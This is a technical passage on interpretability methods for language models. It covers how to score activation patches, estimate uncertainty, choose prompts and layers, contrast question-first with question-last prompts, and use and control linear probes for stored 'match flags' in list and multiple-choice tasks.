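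If the experimenter patches only the item tokens, the model still recomputes the vectors at the commas. The comma after "Cherry" can attend to a state that still represents a cherry and to the unchanged question about fruit, so the model could recompute the original verdict there. An unchanged answer would therefore be little evidence about whether the item state had contained a flag. Hasani and colleagues studied counts by patching the items alone, the separators alone, and both together, and the same three patches are useful here. If patching the separators alone switches the answer, the model has a usable verdict outside the item state, and the claim about where it stores the flag needs changing. If only the joint patch switches the answer, either location may be able to supply the original verdict when only the other is patched.

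### Scoring a patch

The usual scores can lead to different conclusions about the same result. In the invented example below, the model starts with logits of 20 for Cherry, 12 for Ambulance and 10 for each of the other items. Each of the three patches is meant to switch the answer to "Ambulance".

| | Partial switch | Boost to every item | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of Cherry, Ambulance and each other item | 17, 14, 10 | 25, 17, 15 | 13, 13.5, 13 |
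| Total probability of the five items | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 10% |
| Change in Ambulance's logit | +2 | +5 | +1.5 |
| Change in logit difference (Ambulance minus Cherry) | +5 | 0 | +8.5 |
| Probability of Ambulance (0.03% before) | 5% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Ambulance is the top item | no | no | yes |

A patch that raises every item's logit equally leaves the logit difference unchanged, which is one reason Zhang and Nanda recommend this score. The target's logit alone can be misleading. Sen Sharma and colleagues patched concept induction heads, which copy concepts from earlier text, and found that this raised the target's logit by 5.23 on average but made the target the top item in only 8.0% of cases. On lists of people of different nationalities, patching the filter heads raised the target's logit by about the same amount, 5.04, but made the target the top item in 50.4% of cases.

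Researchers often divide the change in logit difference (LD) by the full gap between the two unpatched runs:

recovery = (LD<sub>patched</sub> − LD<sub>destination</sub>) / (LD<sub>source</sub> − LD<sub>destination</sub>)

If the difference is −8 in the destination run, +8 in the source run and −3 after the patch, the recovery is 5/16, or about 0.31. A small gap between the source and destination runs can inflate this number. With a gap of 0.05 logits, a shift of 0.04 counts as a recovery of 0.8. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore checked their results on pairs with a gap of at least 0.10 logits. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) also filters out pairs with small gaps, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one test.

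A list has more than two possible answers, so the experimenter also has to choose what to compare the target with. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the mean logit of the nine alternatives from that of the original answer. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four options, because a component can support an answer by lowering its competitors' logits. An average doesn't show which competitor's logit changed, so the logits of all five items are worth keeping.

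Probability compresses effects near zero. If only Cherry and Ambulance are in play, moving the logit difference from −8 to −3 raises the probability of "Ambulance" from 0.03% to about 5%. Another 5 logits, from −3 to +2, raise it to 88%. Probability also leaves almost no room to detect a patch that works against the target when the target's probability is already near zero. Zhang and Nanda found an example in GPT-2 small, where head 10 of layer 11 lowers the score of the correct name. That name had a probability of only 0.03 in the altered prompt, so no patch could reduce it by more than 0.03. The head reduced it by 0.022, just short of the detection threshold of 0.027, so they missed the head when they used probability but detected it with the logit difference.

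The choice of score also affected where an effect appeared to be. Zhang and Nanda patched feedforward layers in GPT-2 XL on prompts that called for a fact about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower. The effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

These results date from 2023 and come from models of up to 6 billion parameters. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports nearly identical maps of important heads and neurons in Llama-3.1-8B under two different scores, the shift in the whole output distribution and the similarity to an internal vector. This shows that two scores can agree, but it doesn't overturn the earlier warning, because the comparison covers a single task and includes neither the logit difference nor the probability of one answer.

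The share of cases in which the target becomes the top item is the easiest score to interpret, because the flag hypothesis predicts a particular answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this score *causality* and compare the target only with the other items in the list. A patch that severely disrupts the model's output can therefore count as a success, as in the last column of the table. Thavarasa and Sukumar guarded against this by counting a switch only if the two possible answers together had at least 30% of the probability. Under this rule, inserting a random vector of matching size produced a switch in only about 2% of cases. A list experiment can apply the same rule to the total probability of its items.

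A sensible main score is the share of switches to the predicted item, with a minimum total probability. Reporting the logit difference as well would catch partial effects. One measure in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* counts every changed answer, which would be too lenient for a planted flag because it would include switches to an unpredicted answer such as "Shirt".

### Chance and uncertainty

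When Sen Sharma and colleagues erased the supposed flags, Llama-70B still answered 46.09% of 512 question-first prompts correctly, or 236 prompts. They give no confidence interval, but the usual approximation is easy to work out:

standard error = √(0.461 × 0.539 / 512) ≈ 0.022

95% interval = 46.1% ± 1.96 × 2.2 points ≈ 42% to 50%

Random guessing among *k* items succeeds 1/*k* of the time, or 20% for a list of five. If half the lists have four items and half have six, the chance level is the average of 1/4 and 1/6, about 20.8%. But a disrupted model may guess unevenly, for example by favouring the first item. Rotating the answer through all positions balances out such a preference, and tracking an item that fits none of the questions shows how often the model picks an irrelevant item.

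The interval above also assumes that the 512 prompts are independent, but they draw on a limited stock of words and categories. In another test with the same dataset, Sen Sharma and colleagues used 238 objects in 16 categories. If the 512 prompts were spread evenly over 16 categories, each category would have 32. If the model stored flags for fruit but not for clothing, the 32 clothing prompts would tend to give the same result and so provide much less evidence than 32 prompts with separate predicates.

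A standard correction for groups of *m* prompts whose outcomes have a correlation of *ρ* is

effective number of prompts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With *m* = 32 and even a modest correlation of 0.1, 512 prompts are worth about 125, and the interval widens to roughly 37% to 55%. The true correlation is unknown, but resampling the data by predicate and item allows for it without a guess:

1. Draw as many categories as the dataset contains, with replacement, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
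2. Within each drawn category, draw the matching items with replacement, and keep every prompt that belongs to a drawn item.
3. Calculate the score, repeat the procedure several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing items as well as categories matters because one odd item, such as an olive in the fruit category, affects every prompt that uses it. Sen Sharma and colleagues warn that most of their scores for the filter heads come from a single random sample of 512 examples and might change slightly with another sample. Drawing a second sample from the same words would not show how much the result depends on those words.

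McNemar's test compares two patches on the same prompts, using only the prompts on which their outcomes differ. If one patch succeeds and the other fails on 40 prompts, and the reverse happens on 10, the test calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if both directions were equally likely. Thavarasa and Sukumar obtained p-values below 10<sup>−46</sup> in all 18 combinations of model and language. But they used the predicate "greater than 5" in all of those prompts, so the p-values are not evidence about other predicates. They tested four others separately.

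### Choosing prompts and layers

The model should answer nearly all the prompts correctly before any patch. If it wrongly names "Drum" as the vehicle, the experimenter no longer knows which item the saved states should mark. Thavarasa and Sukumar required an accuracy of at least 85%, then dropped every item for which the model failed any of the four related prompts.

If the experimenter keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly, accuracy before patching is 100%, so any disturbance can only lower it. Some of the drop after a patch may therefore have nothing to do with flags. To estimate how much, the experimenter can apply the same patch to question-last prompts selected in the same way. For a fair comparison, the experimenter should keep only prompts that the model answers correctly in both question-first and question-last order.

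The selection rule also limits which prompts the result covers. With Llama-70B, the rule would remove only about 7 of the 1,024 single-match prompts that Sen Sharma and colleagues tested, but 334 of the 1,024 counting prompts. The remaining counting prompts probably have clearer categories or smaller counts than the full set.

Picking the best layer after seeing the results inflates the score. Suppose a patch has no effect and the target wins 20% of the time by chance. If the experimenter tests 50 prompts at each of Llama-70B's 80 layers, the standard error at each layer is 5.7 percentage points. If the layers varied independently, the best of them would reach about 34% on average. Neighbouring layers give similar results, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it. A whole-state patch across all layers doesn't involve choosing a layer, but a patch at the end of the prompt usually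 does.

The usual safeguard is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another set, preferably with different predicates. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* similarly uses separate calibration pairs to fit the directions it patches. Plotting the effect at every layer also helps, because an effect that spans ten neighbouring layers is more convincing than a spike at one.

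Fixing the rule for choosing a layer in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever layer suits them, but the rule itself can be poor. Thavarasa and Sukumar decided beforehand to use the layer where changing the number switched the answer most often. In Qwen3-8B, this rate was almost flat from layer 23 on, so differences of a single item decided which layer was selected. For the Tamil prompts, the rule selected layer 25, where a second measure was 0.57, below the required 0.6. It would have passed at layer 23. They explained the problem and kept the original verdict.

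## Comparing question-first with question-last prompts

The strongest control for the flag test is to put the question after the list. The list, the task and the correct answer stay the same, but the causal mask prevents the model from storing a flag for that question in the items. A patch that acts only on match flags should therefore do nothing in a question-last prompt. If it still changes the answer, it is transferring something else, such as the meaning of the words, or damaging the computation.

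Many controls rest on an assumption about the model. An experimenter who disables random attention heads for comparison, for example, assumes that they play little part in the task. The question-order control needs no such assumption, because the guarantee comes from the architecture. Ok and Lee express a similar guarantee for reading passages as a statement about mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a list, it becomes

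*I*(item states; predicate | list) = 0

When the question comes after the list, the item states contain no information about it beyond what the list itself provides. They could still reflect a guess based on the list. For example, Sen Sharma and colleagues ask for the fruit after the list "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen". Each of their lists for this task contains exactly one match, so a list with two vehicles never comes with the vehicle question, and a model could in principle rule that question out by the time it reads "Scooter". But the guess would be the same whichever question followed.

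The control can also measure the damage done by replacing states. When Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the item states with states from neutral text, which should erase any flags, accuracy in question-last prompts fell from 100% to 96.06%. Lost flags cannot explain that drop, so about 4 points of the much larger drop in question-first prompts may also be damage.

However, the control tests the model only if the patch inserts vectors that differ from the ones already there. Sen Sharma and colleagues also planted flags by inserting item states from other prompts with the same list, and found almost no effect when the question came last. If the text up to each item matches exactly, the inserted states are identical to the ones they replace, so this result is little more than a check of the code.

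### What else changes with the order

The two orders also differ in the distance between the predicate and the answer position, which has nothing to do with flags. The predicate is right next to the answer position when the question comes last, but the whole list separates them when the question comes first.

Distances like these can matter. When Ok and Lee put the passage after the options, the mask kept all four options from attending to it. But compared with putting the passage first, accuracy fell by 22.4 percentage points when the correct option was A and by only 9.9 points when it was D, the option nearest to the passage. Distance probably matters less for short lists of objects. The filter heads in Llama-70B still worked in nearly 80% of cases with seven distractors in the list, and Sen Sharma and colleagues copied the heads' queries before the model had added information about position.

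A more serious problem is that an early question can improve the item states without adding a match flag. In one experiment, Sen Sharma and colleagues kept the question last but put the line "Recall the nationality of these people:" before the list. Copying a predicate from another prompt then worked in 62.5% of cases, up from 50.4%. With a similar line for landmarks, the figure rose from 57.6% to 67.0%. The added line named the kind of fact to recall but not the country the question would ask about, so it could not have produced a flag for that country.

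Putting a question such as "who is from China?" first may also lead the model to recall each person's nationality as it reads the list. If a patch then replaces the item states with neutral ones, it removes the recalled nationality along with any flag, and the experimenter may mistake the loss of the nationality for the loss of a flag. A question-last prompt with a recall line is a better control here because its item states can contain the nationality but not whether it matches the question.

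### How filter heads select an item

With the question last, the model has to compare the items with the predicate after reading the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues traced most of this comparison to the filter heads. They started with pairs of question-last prompts that had different predicates and no items in common. Suppose the predicate is "is a fruit" in the source prompt and "is a vehicle" in the destination prompt, which lists "Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter, Phone". If a head's query at the source's final colon encodes "is a fruit", copying it into the destination should shift the head's attention from "Scooter" to "Peach".

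One head alone rarely changed the answer. The strongest, head 19 in layer 35, raised the target's logit by 3.55, and the next strongest raised it by 1.35. The unpatched heads were still using the vehicle predicate and could counteract the change. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore searched for a group of heads to patch together:

1. On 1,024 examples, save the query of every head at the last token of both prompts.
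2. Give each head a mask value *m* of 0 or 1, and replace its query in the destination run with *m* · *q*<sub>source</sub> + (1 − *m*) · *q*<sub>destination</sub>. A head with *m* = 1 gets the source query, and a head with *m* = 0 keeps its own.
3. Learn the mask values for all heads together by minimising this loss:

loss = −(logit of target) + (mean logit of the other items) + *λ* · (sum of mask values)

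The last term adds a penalty for each head in the group. With *λ* = 0.02, the search selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total, mostly in the middle layers. Lowering *λ* added irrelevant heads, and raising it removed heads that were necessary for the patch to work. Choosing 79 heads by their attention patterns or individual effects gave weaker results.

Copying the queries of these 79 heads made the target the top item in 86.3% of cases for object categories. The search partly optimised for this, so other kinds of question are a better test. The same heads, which were chosen using only objects, reached 83.6% for professions. For rhymes they reached 4.1%, so the model must use a different mechanism to find the word that rhymes with "glue".

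The copied query might have encoded the source answer instead of the predicate. A query for "Plum" would probably fit "Apple" better than "Watch". To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues used source prompts whose lists contained no correct answer, and the patch still worked in 410 of 512 cases (80%). They also added the queries for two predicates together, such as fruit and vehicle. In 65% of cases, the model chose the one item that satisfied either predicate.

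In another experiment, Sen Sharma and colleagues tested the keys by copying in the fruit query and then swapping the filter heads' keys between the target and an item that fitted neither question, such as "Peach" and "Watch". The fruit query now matched the peach key at the position of "Watch", and the heads copied the value from there. The unrelated item became the top answer in 432 of 552 cases (78.3%).

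In a question-last prompt, the keys cannot contain a flag for the question, so this swap must have moved word meanings. In a question-first prompt, the same swap would not show which route the model uses, because exchanging the keys of "Cherry" and "Shirt" should redirect attention to "Shirt" whether the keys contain meanings or flags.

The model needs these heads for this task. Sen Sharma and colleagues disabled them by blocking everything they bring to the last token except information from the start-of-text marker. Accuracy was then 22.5%, close to guessing from a list of five. It was 99.6% when they blocked 79 random heads instead, and 88.3% when they blocked 79 function vector heads, which encode a task shown through examples.

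But not every task required the filter heads. When the question was whether the list contained a certain kind of item, such as a kitchen appliance, blocking the 21 heads found for that task left accuracy at 98.6%. The model could not have stored flags in these prompts either, because the question came after the list. High accuracy with the filter heads blocked is therefore not enough to show that a model uses flags.

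### Moving the question to the front

When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question before the list in both prompts, copying the queries of the filter heads almost never changed the answer to the target. The success rate was near zero in Llama-70B and 5.5% in Gemma-27B. For Gemma-27B, the four combinations of prompt order gave these success rates:

| Query copied from | Into a question-last prompt | Into a question-first prompt |
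|---|---|---|
| Question-last prompt | 82.4% | 41.2% |
| Question-first prompt | 19.0% | 5.5% |

Putting the question first in the destination prompt halved the success rate, from 82.4% to 41.2%. Putting it first in the source prompt cut the rate by more than three quarters, to 19.0%. The main difference seems to be that the filter heads' queries contain much less information about the predicate when the question comes first. The eager route would explain this, since its query only has to pick out an item flagged "yes".

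The 41.2% result shows that the item states in question-first prompts still contain word meanings that filter heads can use. When given a clear query for another predicate, these heads often overrode whatever supported the original answer.

In Llama-70B, copying queries from question-first prompts into question-last prompts worked 39.8% of the time. This is far above chance, because an ineffective patch normally leaves the original answer in place. Copying the queries of random heads never worked. Sen Sharma and colleagues concluded that the two routes operate in parallel. However, the 39.8% success rate shows only that the queries contain the predicate, not that the model uses it when it answers question-first prompts.

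The result might also be near zero because different heads compare items with the predicate when the question comes first. The search that found the 79 heads used question-last prompts. Running it again on question-first prompts would test this explanation.

Sen Sharma and colleagues already provide some evidence by copying the full vectors at the last two tokens, one layer at a time. Patching a layer this way changes the input to every head at those tokens in the next layer. In question-last prompts, patching a layer between about 30 and 55 made the target the top item in roughly 70% of cases. In question-first prompts, patching the same layers raised the target's logit, but it never exceeded the original answer's logit. Beyond layer 60, the patch copied the source answer.

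These results fit the flag hypothesis, under which copying "choose the item marked yes" from one prompt to another should leave the answer unchanged. They don't prove it, because after a patch at layer 40, later heads can still retrieve the original predicate from the question, and may do so more effectively in one prompt order than in the other.

### The same heads in both orders

The online post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* seems to contradict this account, because it reports that the model uses nearly the same heads in both orders. It ranks heads by *direct effect*, the amount that a head's output adds to the correct answer's logit without passing through later heads or feedforward networks.

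The three pairings of model and task were a 70-billion-parameter model on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model on vocabulary, and another 3-billion-parameter model on finding a given word among the options. For each pairing, the author listed the heads that together supplied 80% of the direct effect, once with the question before the options and once with it after. The top heads were the same and in the same order in both lists, and very few heads appeared in only one.

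The author's conclusion that the models mostly don't use flags assumes that a head reads the same kind of information in both orders, which isn't necessarily true. For example, suppose a head's keys have three components, for fruit, vehicle and match. In a question-last prompt, the key of "Cherry" is (1, 0, 0) and that of "Ambulance" is (0, 1, 0). If the fruit question comes first, the key of "Cherry" becomes (1, 0, 1), because the model has added a match flag.

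Suppose the head's query for the fruit question is (4, 0, 0) when the question comes last and (1, 0, 3) when it comes first. In both orders, the query's dot product is 4 with the key of "Cherry" and 0 with the key of "Ambulance". Each item therefore gets the same attention in both orders, and the head could have the same direct effect, even though the score for "Cherry" comes entirely from meaning when the question is last and mostly from the flag when it is first.

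Patching the head's query from a vehicle prompt into a fruit prompt shows the difference. The table below gives the head's scores for "Cherry" and "Ambulance" in the fruit prompt after the patch.

| Query copied from a vehicle prompt | Into a question-last fruit prompt | Into a question-first fruit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question-last: (0, 4, 0) | Cherry 0, Ambulance 4 | Cherry 0, Ambulance 4 |
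| Question-first: (0, 1, 3) | Cherry 0, Ambulance 1 | Cherry 3, Ambulance 1 |

The head switches strongly to "Ambulance" when the query comes from a question-last prompt. It switches weakly when a query from a question-first prompt is patched into a question-last prompt, and it stays with "Cherry" when both prompts put the question first. This resembles the results for Gemma-27B, except that the invented head switches equally strongly in both cells of the top row. In a real model, unpatched heads that read the flag could make the switch less reliable in question-first prompts.

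Heads of this kind would reconcile the two findings, but nobody has shown that the heads in the post work this way. A good test would use a vehicle prompt and a fruit prompt with the same list, both with the question first, and copy only these heads' keys at the list items from the vehicle prompt to the fruit prompt. The heads' attention should move to "Ambulance" if they read flags and stay on "Cherry" if they read meanings.

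*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024), by Tulchinskii and colleagues, leaves the same uncertainty. Its method picks an answer by comparing a head's query at the last token with the same head's key at the line break after each option. A high score identifies the chosen option, but the key could contain either a verdict on the option or a summary of its meaning. The post on correct-answer features also describes heads that attend to the line break after the correct option.

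Measuring direct effects may miss the heads that choose the option. In the post, the models answered with an option's letter, so some heads could have selected the option while later ones converted it into a letter. Sen Sharma and colleagues found signs of this division when they copied the outputs of filter heads between prompts with lettered options. Copying them raised the scores of two letters: the letter of the source answer and the letter of the option in the source answer's old position. They suggest that later parts of the model may use the position to look up the letter, though they call the results somewhat inconclusive.

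The requirement of 90% accuracy in both orders also makes flags harder to find, because it tends to select models that can do without them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.6% on one type of question when the question came first, but only 55.2% when it came last. The model may depend more on information stored at the options, but the 90% rule excluded this case.

The author acknowledges that the experiments cover only the Llama 3 family and that a list of heads gives an incomplete picture of a mechanism. A flag might also work through indirect effects, which the analysis does not measure, or support another mechanism in particular cases. The post therefore gives good reason to doubt that flags are the only way models answer multiple-choice questions, but it provides much less evidence on whether Llama-70B uses them in simple lists.

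### What options gain from earlier text

In Ok and Lee's reading-passage experiments, the question came before the options in both orders, so the option states could always depend on it. When the passage came last, the option states could not depend on the passage, which lowered accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points.

They tested two other explanations for the loss and found evidence against both. The first was that models are unused to passages at the end. Instruction-tuned models should then show a larger gap, because their training data more often puts the passage first, but across nine pairs of models, the base and instruction-tuned versions had almost the same gap. Giving the models five worked examples also raised passage-last accuracy by only 3.1 points. The second explanation was that models forget the options, but they could repeat the options at least as accurately with the passage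 last as with it first.

The gap was smaller in models without a causal mask at the options. It was 2.30 points for models that process the whole prompt in both directions before generating an answer, and 0.02 points for models such as BERT, which have no causal mask anywhere. These older models also differ from Llama in other ways, but the results fit the explanation that the options' representations need information from the passage.

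The contribution of the option states is harder to estimate. When Ok and Lee blocked the options from attending to an earlier passage, accuracy fell further than when they moved the passage to the end. The options could not attend to the passage in either case, so some of the drop probably comes from forcing the model into an unfamiliar state. But the small gain from copying option states into passage-last prompts may understate their role, because the patch left the early layers unchanged.

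Repeating the options after the passage helped more, raising accuracy by 8.2 points, since tokens in the second copy could attend to the passage. Asking the model to reason step by step cut the gap to 7.47 points, which fits the same explanation because the reasoning comes after both the passage and the options.

When the passage came last, accuracy on reading-comprehension questions was nearly the same as with no passage, whereas Llama-70B handles object lists almost perfectly in either order. Reading-comprehension questions may therefore be a better place than object lists to look for stored verdicts, because the model depends more on what it has stored at the options.

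But the useful information at an option may be evidence from the passage instead of a verdict. If the passage says that Anna took the train and Ben took the bus, the state of "Anna" could contain "took the train" whatever the question is. To test which it contains, an experimenter could keep the passage and options the same, change the question from "who took the train?" to "who took the bus?", and copy the option states from the first prompt into the second. The answer would stay "Ben" if the copied states contain evidence and change to "Anna" if they contain verdicts.

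## Reading the flag with a probe, and what that leaves open

Before patching anything, an experimenter can check whether a match flag can be read from the item states. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden vectors without changing the model. Each training example combines one item with one question. The input is the vector *r* at one of the item's tokens, at one layer. The label is the value the flag should have, so "Cherry" has the label 1 after the fruit question and 0 after the vehicle question.

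A linear probe gives every number in the vector a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

score = *w* · *r* + *b*

probability of a match = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−score</sup>)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the probabilities fit the labels. A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The weights also define a direction in the space of hidden vectors, and an experimenter can later patch that direction.

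A linear probe cannot easily do the matching itself. Suppose that each item state were simply the sum of a part for the item and a part for the question. Whatever the weights, the scores would then satisfy

score(Cherry, fruit) + score(Ambulance, vehicle) = score(Cherry, vehicle) + score(Ambulance, fruit)

For a probe to be correct, both scores on the left must be positive and both on the right must be negative, which is impossible. If a linear probe gets all four cases right, the model has probably already combined the item with the question. A probe with a hidden layer could do the combining itself, so its success would be weaker evidence that the model has done more than copy the predicate.

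Accuracy is a poor measure when only one item in five is a match, because a probe that always predicts "no match" is right 80% of the time. Researchers often use the *AUC*, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen match higher than a randomly chosen non-match. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The obvious places to read the flag are the item's last token and the comma or line break after it. Each layer needs its own probe, because the same information may lie along different directions at different depths. A probe on the vector that enters the first layer is an easy check. It should do no better than chance, because that vector depends on the token but not on the question.

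### Controls for a flag probe

Even that first-layer probe can beat chance if the labels are unbalanced. With questions about fruit, vehicles and musical instruments, Shirt and Pen never match. A probe that ignores the question and scores Cherry, Ambulance and Drum above Shirt and Pen has an AUC of 0.75. If we add questions about clothing and stationery, each item matches exactly one of the five questions, so any probe that ignores the question has an AUC of 0.5.

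Question-last prompts test whether the balancing worked. Because the question comes after the list, the state of "Cherry" is the same for every question, and a probe trained and tested on these prompts should stay at chance. If it reaches 0.6, something in the choice of words and labels lets it predict the answer without the question, and a question-first result of 0.65 would be weak evidence for a flag.

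A probe with thousands of weights can also memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. On vectors from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was about as accurate on the real task but much better at learning random labels. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's real and random scores *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

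The equivalent for flags is to give each pair of item and question a random label, such as "no" for Cherry and fruit, and use the same label in every list. A probe that does nearly as well on these labels as on the real ones may have memorised the pairs.

Testing on new items and new predicates prevents this kind of memorisation. An experimenter could train the probe on fruit and vehicles, then test it on instruments, with no words from the training lists. If the model stores the same "yes" signal for every predicate, the probe should still work. If the probe fails, the model may have a separate signal for each category, or the probe may have learned something specific to fruit and vehicles.

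List position can also help a probe if matches are more common in some positions than in others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar problem with probes that predicted whether patching a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed, because patching succeeded more often for earlier states. One of its controls shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 main comparisons, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B. For a list, the experimenter would shuffle labels only among items at the same position, such as all the third items.

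### Probes on multiple-choice options

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for per-option verdicts in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Each prompt gave a question, four lettered options on separate lines, and then "Answer: (", so the model had to reply with a letter. They trained linear probes on the line break after each option, using 90% of 2,365 school science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset, and tested them on the rest. They kept all four options of a question in the same split.

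The probes did poorly in early layers, improved through the middle ones and remained strong through the last. Wong and colleagues then applied them, without retraining, to 100 questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" The AUC and the share of questions on which the right option scored highest both reached 1.0 in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen.

The colour task comes from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), where the questions named real objects, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Wong and colleagues removed the names so that the models could not answer from what they had already learned about the objects.

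A second set of probes read either the line break after the last option or the tokens of "Answer: (" to predict which of the four options would win. The winner became readable at the line break starting in the middle layers, but at the answer tokens only in later layers.

Wong and colleagues tested whether these probes were reading the winning option's letter or its place in the list by reassigning the letters and leaving the option texts where they were, so the first option might now have the letter C. At the line break after the last option, the probes could identify only the winning option's place, and near the end of the prompt, only its new letter. The models apparently selected an option soon after reading the list and computed its letter later. Wiegreffe and colleagues had already found that the letter depended heavily on the last token's vector in a few middle layers, such as layer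 24 of the 32 in Olmo 7B Instruct.

### What the labels leave open

Wong and colleagues trained the per-option probes to predict the option that the model would select. Only one option per question can have that label, so the probes cannot distinguish a match flag from a winner mark. The causal mask helps a little because the line break after option A comes before options B, C and D, so a final decision cannot be stored there. But once A looks right, the model could mark the later options as losers without evaluating their content.

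Lists with two matches help distinguish a match flag from a winner mark, as they do in patching. An experimenter could train the probe on lists with one fruit and then apply it to "Cherry, Shirt, Pen, Ambulance, Peach" with the question "what is the first fruit?" Peach should score about as high as Cherry if the probe reads a match flag, and about as low as Shirt if it reads a winner mark.

The perfect scores on colours are weaker evidence than they seem, because only the right option's word appears in the question, so detecting a repeated word is enough to solve the task. Wong and colleagues recognised this and trained on science questions to reduce the problem, but a direction that partly tracks how closely an option is related to the question would also transfer perfectly to colours. A harder version would be "The box is white and the lid is grey. What color is the lid?" Both colour words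 then appear in the question, and asking about the box instead reverses the labels.

The science questions have a different weakness. Their options generally belong to a single question, so the same option rarely appears as both right and wrong. If correct options tended to be longer or more precisely worded, a probe could identify them from those cues even if the model stored no match flag. Wong and colleagues did not test for length or position biases, and all their prompts put the question first, so they have no question-last baseline for measuring how much such cues contribute.

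### Readable information that has no effect

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the language model BERT used the information that probes could read from it:

1. Train a linear probe to read a grammatical property from the model's vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the probe used.
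3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common label.
4. Let the model predict words from the altered vectors, and compare its accuracy with the original.

In Elazar and colleagues' study of BERT, probes were 85.1% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. But removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing basic parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so most of the loss came from removing the part-of-speech information rather than from general damage. Across the six properties studied, how accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate significantly with how much word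 prediction depended on it.

They removed information about phrase boundaries just before BERT's word-prediction layer, and suggest that the model may use it earlier. The same could happen with a match flag. If attention heads read the flag at layer 40, removing it at layer 60 would have no effect, although a probe could still read it there.

Recent language models show similar gaps. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) put 80 yes-or-no questions to models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The text of each question contradicted common knowledge, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a linear probe at the last token recovered the answer supported by the text at least 96.9% of the time, but the models gave that answer 35% to 52.5% of the time. Control probes with shuffled labels scored 30 to 36 points below the real ones.

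Ding and Zhang also intervened on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They found a direction that separated pairs of prompts with opposite answers, and changed only the vector's component along it. This shifted the model's accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Copying the whole vector from a matching question that agreed with common knowledge corrected 57.1% of 42 wrong answers. However, removing the direction eliminated 96.3% of the difference between the model's output probabilities for paired prompts, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The model's output therefore depended on the direction, even though changing it was not enough to switch the answer.

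In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe at the final layer recovered the correct value on 73.9% of the trials the model answered wrongly, about 37 times the chance rate. A model can therefore contain the correct answer and still give a different one.

Sometimes a probe reads a mixture of information the model uses and information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that approximates a hidden vector as a sum of a few *features* from a large set, each with its own direction. Of the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 2 were among the 16 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False".

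Removing features that ranked high on both counts switched 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many Tiwari and colleagues removed. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe switched 6%, and removing random features switched 1%. A flag probe might similarly give much of its weight to information that the model doesn't use. Patching along the probe's direction would then be a weak test, even if the model does use a flag.

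### Patching along the probe's direction

Wong and colleagues did patch along their probe's direction. They used pairs of prompts in which the correct option had exchanged either its letter or its text with another option. With the probe's weights scaled to a vector *w* of length 1, the patch at a line break was

new vector = destination vector + (*w* · source vector − *w* · destination vector) *w*

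If the source vector has a value of 3 along the probe's direction and the destination vector has −2, the patch adds 5 along that direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. They scored each patch by its recovery, which they calculated from the source answer's logit alone instead of a logit difference. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the logit reached its value in the source run. The table gives the average recovery from patching the single direction and from patching the whole vector at the line break.

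| Where each source state went | What was patched | Llama, letters exchanged | Llama, texts exchanged | Qwen, letters exchanged | Qwen, texts exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option with the same text | Probe direction | −0.01 | −0.281 | 0.047 | −0.003 |
| Option with the same text | Whole vector | 1.02 | 0.702 | 0.760 | 0.713 |
| Option with the same letter | Probe direction | 0.870 | 0.747 | 0.450 | 0.380 |
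| Option with the same letter | Whole vector | 0.937 | 0.178 | 0.717 | 0.910 |

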